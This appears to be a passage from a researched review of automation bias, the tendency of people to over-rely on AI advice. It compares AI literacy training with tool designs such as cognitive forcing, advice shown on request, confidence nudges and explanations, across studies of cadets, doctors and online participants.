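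The text did not make students take longer to decide whether to use each suggestion, since both groups took about a minute and a half. Students who spent more time on wrong suggestions tended to accept fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who spent more time on right suggestions also tended to reject more of them (0.35). Urging students to slow down might therefore not have improved their judgement either.

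Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more so about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that they may have already known the limitations. If so, the text reminded them of these without helping them apply what they knew. Similarly, Vicente and Matute's students could estimate an AI's error rate but still followed its wrong labels.

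Other AI literacy training has had better results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who reduced over-reliance with a short text warning people that an AI did worse on data unlike its training data. That text had the advantage of telling people when to be careful. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), 76 French pupils who took a two-hour workshop did better on a science task than 40 who did not, and judged the AI's answers more accurately. Unlike a four-minute text, a two-hour workshop leaves time for practice. But these results can be attributed to the workshop only if the two groups were similar beforehand.

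### West Point cadets and the public

A longer education might do more than any of these courses. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. All cadets there learn to work with AI tools and study how to use military technology responsibly.

The public's answers came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. If people follow the same pattern as they learn, a short course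 could take a beginner from distrust to over-trust. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that this happens.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets only with people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Everyone had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more. In most cases, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

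| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Average age | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Background in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Changed their answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row covers only the easier aircraft, which people could identify from what they saw. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. By either measure, cadets made these errors less than half as often as the public. The adjustment accounted for age, sex, practice accuracy, background in AI and attitudes to AI.

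Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training explains the gap, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The two groups were nearly the same age, so age is unlikely to explain the gap.

Skill at the task could explain more. The public got 52% right in practice, and guessing would have given 50%. A cadet who has recognised the wing shape has more reason to keep an answer when an adviser disagrees than someone who is guessing. The gap remained after adjustment for practice accuracy, but accuracy on five aircraft is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of skill's effect.

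Selection may matter too. The cadets had got through competitive admissions, and only 45% of those contacted completed the survey. The members of the public surveyed came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Chatbots became widely available between the two surveys, so the cadets had had more time to see AI make mistakes.

The cadets knew more about AI and had used it more. But when Kahn and colleagues analyzed both groups together, people with a stronger background in AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. This is evidence against familiarity with AI as the explanation for the gap, although the measure was crude, with only two quiz questions on how AI works. Familiarity would be the most useful explanation for a trainer, because a course can increase it.

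Cadets were also about half as likely as the public to change their answer after advice from a human. This may reflect a general reluctance to change their minds rather than AI literacy. Military training could have taught them to hold to a decision under pressure.

The best evidence for Kahn and colleagues' interpretation is that the cadets responded to information about testing. They changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from advisers described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% of those from advisers described as still being tested. The public changed theirs about equally often for both (11.7% and 11.4%). Responding to the description could not have improved the cadets' accuracy, because the tested advisers in this experiment were no more accurate than the others. In general, though, it is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, and a course can teach people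 to ask about testing.

It is unclear whether the cadets' caution led them to reject more correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that "algorithm aversion", which they define as rejecting correct advice, occurred in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. Only about half of the advice was correct, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe unless the count includes trials in which people's first answer already agreed with the advice and they had nothing to change.

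Rejecting correct advice can be disastrous in war. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

West Point could test the effect of its AI teaching by randomly assigning some cadets to take it a term earlier than others. If it gave both groups the same aircraft task before the second group started, selection, age and year could no longer explain any difference between the groups.

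### Professional experience without AI training

People can also learn to reject wrong advice by becoming better at their own job. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 doctors training as radiologists. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging. The researchers grouped them by clinical experience, not by how much they had learned about AI.

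The doctors read 15 invented cases, each with a written description of the scan, an AI's estimate of the cancer risk and its interpretation. They then chose a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan in a few months. Each doctor saw some cases with a suitable risk estimate and others with a misleading one, which differed from the suitable estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points.

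| | Right recommendation with a suitable estimate | Right recommendation with a misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the patient had cancer and the AI understated the risk, the less experienced doctors made the right recommendation 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the AI's estimate was suitable. The more experienced doctors' accuracy did not drop in this way.

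The more experienced doctors also recognised the bad estimates. On a five-point scale, their typical confidence in the AI was 5 when its estimate was suitable and 1 when it was misleading. For the less experienced doctors, it fell only from 4 to 3. They seem to have had some doubts, but they often followed the AI.

The doctors struggled partly because they lacked skill. Even with a suitable estimate, they put only 44% of the cancer cases in the right group of BI-RADS categories. An AI literacy course could teach them that the estimate might be wrong, but it would not teach them which findings suggest cancer.

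This small study probably overstates how well experience protects people. The doctors read descriptions in which someone had already picked out the important findings, whereas a radiologist has to find them in the image. Many of the wrong estimates were also extreme. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which used real images, even very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The two groups in Atman's study may also have differed in more than experience, because the researchers could not assign participants a level of experience.

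A hospital could test whether AI training adds anything to clinical skill by giving an AI literacy course to a random half of its junior doctors and a random half of its senior ones. If the course helped only the senior doctors, that would suggest that people need to know the subject before they can use warnings about AI. The hospital might then do better to teach its junior doctors more radiology first.

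### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of "automation bias". Article 4, in the wording that took effect in February 2025, required organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

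## Training a checking routine or building it into the tool

A doctor may know that the software makes mistakes and that she tends to accept them, but still have no plan for checking its advice on the next patient. A checking routine gives her a short sequence of steps to follow whenever she gets advice.

### The routine step by step

In one version, the trainee records her own answer and how confident she is in it, and names one alternative, before she sees the advice. She then looks for a fact that would prove the advice wrong before she decides.

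Suppose a 61-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain. The software has already analysed his notes and heart tracing. The times in this example are rough guesses.

| Step | What the doctor does | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Record an answer and a confidence | Writes "heart attack, 65%" | 20 seconds |
| Name one alternative | Writes "torn aorta" | 15 seconds |
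| View the advice | Reads "heart attack, 90%", with a recommendation to give blood thinners | None, as she would read it anyway |
| Look for the fact that would prove it wrong | Measures his blood pressure in both arms and gets 152 and 118 | 90 seconds |
| Decide | Holds back the blood thinners and orders a scan | None |

Recording an answer counters the preference for mental ease because the doctor has to read the notes and the tracing before she can write anything. Naming an alternative counters the wish for quick closure by keeping a second possibility open when she sees the software's answer, and it may also stop her from settling too early on her own first answer. Looking for a disproving fact counters both, since it takes effort and reopens a question that feels settled. The software agreed with her in this case, so without the routine she would have had little reason to look for one.

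She needs to be most careful when her confidence is low. If she had written 40%, she might have accepted the software's answer just to be rid of the doubt.

A large difference in blood pressure between the arms is a recognised sign of a torn aorta, which blood thinners can make much worse. It doesn't prove the software wrong, but it is a good reason to scan first. In most patients the two readings will be similar, and she should then go ahead with the treatment. A trainer should include plenty of practice cases with similar readings, so that trainees don't learn to reject good advice.

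The routine adds about two minutes per case. If it prevents one serious mistake in every 50 cases, doctors spend about 100 minutes on checks for each mistake prevented. That time is much easier to justify for catching a torn aorta than for choosing between two similar skin creams, so a department has to decide which cases need every step.

### Remembering the steps or having software enforce them

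A doctor who learned the routine on a course has to remember it and choose to use it. She is most likely to skip it when she is tired or busy, which is also when she most wants a quick or easy answer. Software can remove the choice by hiding its diagnosis until she has entered her own, a form of cognitive forcing that doesn't depend on her memory.

But software can only enforce what it can record. If it requires an answer and an alternative, a doctor in a hurry can type "heart attack" and "other" in three seconds. Requiring the blood pressure in both arms would be harder to bypass, because she would have to invent a reading. That only works when the designer knows in advance which fact would matter, and in an unusual case the doctor has to work out which fact matters herself.

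### The nutrition experiment

Much of the research on enforced steps builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

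Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, sometimes with a note of how confident the AI was. In the remaining designs, which used cognitive forcing, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. Each participant tried two designs chosen at random.

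| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter. People still did far worse than those with no AI on the questions the AI got wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

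Cognitive forcing may have brought no overall gain because it lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that people who saw its suggestion at once chose correctly on about 72% of those, compared with about 67% for people with cognitive forcing. By the break-even formula, the forcing designs would increase errors with any AI that is right more than about 79% of the time. These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded and adjusted averages.

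The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The 30-second wait may have worked about as well as recording an answer, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. When the advice was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least, which is a clearer sign of a conflict between preference and performance. An employer who lets staff choose the tool they like most may end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

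Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants into halves by their need for cognition. Cognitive forcing reduced how often high scorers followed wrong suggestions, from 77% to 57%. The rate for low scorers fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, forcing also raised the share of answers that were entirely right, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among high scorers but only from 3% to 6% among low scorers.

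The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because a significant benefit among those who scored high on liking to think, but not among those who scored low, doesn't show that the two halves differ. Both halves got better at choosing the ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong, and by similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points). High scorers disliked the forcing designs, while low scorers rated them about the same as the other designs, so a dislike of thinking may not be what makes people resent an extra step.

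The participants were not experts, and no one's health depended on their choices. The approach may fail altogether in a more serious setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

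### Advice on request or only after a disagreement

In newer experiments, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues delayed an AI's advice or showed it only in some cases (*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 2026). Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, as a border guard does with a passport. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly, closer to the accuracy of a good workplace tool than the 75% in the nutrition experiment.

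In the first experiment, 80 people judged half of the pairs with the AI's verdict on the screen and half with a verdict they could call up by pressing a key. When they had to ask for the verdict, they did so about 27% of the time and usually followed it. Having to ask made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. They did slightly worse on pairs that the AI got right, because they often hadn't looked at its verdict. They did somewhat better on pairs that it got wrong, though not significantly.

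In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but sometimes had to request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for 13% of pairs, and then agreed with the AI less often than usual, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for a verdict when they can't decide and ask for more detail when they already doubt the verdict. If so, offering detail on request may do little to persuade people to accept good advice they already doubt.

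In the third experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answer. They also judged some pairs with the verdict on screen from the start, and some without any AI.

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying or withholding advice can reduce over-reliance, but that people then reject more correct advice. The first experiment supports the second point. The figures from the third, converted into shares of wrong and right verdicts, suggest more over-reliance and less rejection of correct advice.

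| | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: final answer matched it | 28% | 38% |
| AI right: final answer differed from it | 6% | 4% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The paper counts over-reliance only when people saw the verdict, and by that count it fell from 2.1% of all pairs to 0.9%. In another 1.9% of pairs, a participant's own first answer matched the AI's mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. In these cases they were not following advice, but the figure for people who saw the verdict at once also includes mistakes they would have made alone, so a fair comparison has to count both kinds of mistake. The gap between 28% and 38% is uncertain because each person had only three pairs with a wrong verdict in each condition. Still, people were significantly less accurate on those pairs when the verdict appeared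 only after a disagreement. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

People who saw that the AI disagreed with them switched to its answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. They were fairly good at telling when to switch, even with no explanation from the AI.

The third experiment shows that it is dangerous for a checking routine to treat agreement as confirmation. The doctor with the chest pain patient reached the same wrong answer as the software, so a tool that alerted her only when their answers differed would not have caught the error. She should look for the fact that would disprove the advice whether or not it matches her own answer, at least when a mistake would be serious.

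### What to ask and when to interrupt

The type of question people must answer also affects how often they accept faulty work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the work, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another said how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. Faulty work was accepted least often by the group asked about assumptions and most often by the group asked about changed steps. Yet users rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful. Answering both kinds brought no clear benefit.

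That difference in over-reliance was the only significant one, and neither kind of question gave clearly different results from having no questions. The paper's adjusted analysis adds to the doubt because it reverses two results in the raw figures, where people were most accurate with the assumption questions and less accurate on faulty work than on sound work. The reversal may have happened because the analysis accidentally scored mistakes as successes. If so, its finding that people high in actively open-minded thinking were less accurate would also be reversed.

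Interrupting people only when they are likely to need it could reduce the burden on them. *Adjust for Trust* tested a 10-second pause after the AI's recommendation, used only when a user's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate, perhaps because it gave trusting users time to notice mistakes. When trust was below 5, the researchers instead showed a message that the AI was "thinking" before it gave its recommendation. They hoped this delay would make people readier to accept good advice, but it didn't, perhaps because waiting longer gave sceptical users no new reason to believe the advice.

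To use such a pause at work, an employer would need to know how much each person trusts the tool at that moment. Asking people before every decision would itself interrupt their work. Pausing only for high-risk decisions would be simpler, but it would also slow down people who were already being careful.

### A traffic light beside the advice

After their trials of AI-trained physicians, Qazi and colleagues tested a change to the tool. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

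Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw a nudge, a prompt that steers a decision without restricting it. The nudge showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. It also gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. The physicians didn't have to record an answer first, so the nudge was a warning about particular cases, not cognitive forcing.

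Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial's abstract gives only the average effect over all six cases, not separate effects for cases with wrong advice and cases with right advice. Three possible splits, all consistent with that average, show how much those two effects could differ.

| Change with sound advice | Change with faulty advice | Average change if 90% of advice is sound |
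|---|---|---|
| −5 points | +20 points | −2.5 points |
| None | +15 points | +1.5 points |
| +5 points | +10 points | +5.5 points |

The nudge could raise physicians' scores in the trial but lower them in ordinary work if red and amber lights also made them doubt sound recommendations. If green lights reassured them about sound recommendations, the nudge would help in both settings. Anyone considering the nudge needs separate figures for sound and unsound recommendations more than they need the average.

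The lights may also have been more accurate in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors, and other language models may detect a planted error more easily than one ChatGPT made itself. Models trained on similar text may share ChatGPT's own mistakes and give them a green light. A physician who has learned to trust the light would then have less reason to check than before.

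Still, a signal about a particular case gives people information that a general warning does not. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several interface designs, found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Showing its past performance seemed to make people rely on it more, even when it was wrong. The two parts of Qazi's nudge resemble these two kinds of information, but the physicians saw both together, so we can't tell from the trial whether the accuracy figure helped.

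### Explanations

Designers often try to reduce over-reliance by having the AI explain its advice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to check the advice themselves. Their review left out conference papers and preprints, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations.

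Explaining an AI's answer can make the same person less likely to over-rely on it in one way and more likely in another. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to put items into price classes with help from an AI, with or without an explanation of which features had led to its answer. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up a correct first answer for a wrong recommendation. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both of these views were associated with giving up correct answers more often. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people used a right recommendation to correct their own mistake.

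Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's trust or sense of responsibility. People who already trusted the AI may have rated it as more competent and followed it more, so the experiment is weaker evidence about why people followed the AI than about the effect of the explanations. An explanation is probably most useful when it makes the advice quicker to check, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments. For the chest pain patient, "measure the pressure in both arms" would be more useful than a list of the symptoms that fit a heart attack.

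### Choosing between training and redesign

A built-in step is likely to last longer than a trained habit, because it appears every time and nobody has to remember it. But people may put less thought into it over time and learn to type a quick guess to reach the advice, just as they click through other messages. The nutrition experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether the benefit would last through months of daily use.

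Enforcement also takes more staff time than it seems to. Suppose 200 staff each receive 40 pieces of advice a day, and the software makes them spend 20 seconds recording an answer each time. That takes 44 hours of staff time a day. A two-hour course for all of them takes 400 hours, about as much as nine working days of the enforced step. But staff who follow a trained routine spend the same 20 seconds on each piece of advice, so training saves time only if they skip the routine. Limiting the step to the riskiest tenth of the advice would reduce the time to about four and a half hours a day with either approach.

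Training has the advantage when the tool changes. A hospital can add a checking step to software it controls, or ask the supplier to add one, but it can't add one to a chatbot that a doctor opens on her own phone. A doctor who has learned the routine can use it there too, if the habit carries over. The experiments on built-in steps don't show that people keep recording their own answer once the software stops requiring it.

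Both approaches depend on motivation, but training depends on it more. A trained doctor has to want to start the routine and then do it properly. With an enforced step, she only has to want to do it properly, though the results for people with a low need for cognition suggest that some doctors may not. An employer could help by requiring evidence of a check, such as the second blood pressure reading, rather than an opinion.

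Direct comparisons of the two approaches are limited. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on diagnosis without AI in which steps at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about errors in thinking. Skitka's 2000 flight experiment tested both approaches, and a lesson on automation bias helped more than the word "Verify" on the display. That result favours training, but the word was a weak built-in check because students could ignore it.

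Qazi's nudge trial combined the two without comparing them. According to the trial's registration, every participant had to have completed at least 10 hours of training on language models. The result shows that a change to the tool can help people who have already had training, but not whether the training contributed or whether untrained physicians would have gained more or less from the lights.

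To compare the two approaches, a hospital could randomly assign staff to four groups. One would learn the routine, another would use software that enforces its first steps, a third would have both, and the last would have neither. With 36 people in each group, 72 would have the training and 72 would not. If each person sees six wrong recommendations, that is about enough people to detect a fall from 60% to 45% in how often wrong advice is followed. The same 144 people could also be used to test the effect of the software. Testing whether training makes the enforced steps work better would take about four times as many people, if that extra benefit were also 15 percentage points. Some months later, the hospital should test all four groups again on a different tool that shows its advice at once, to see who still forms an answer before looking at the advice.
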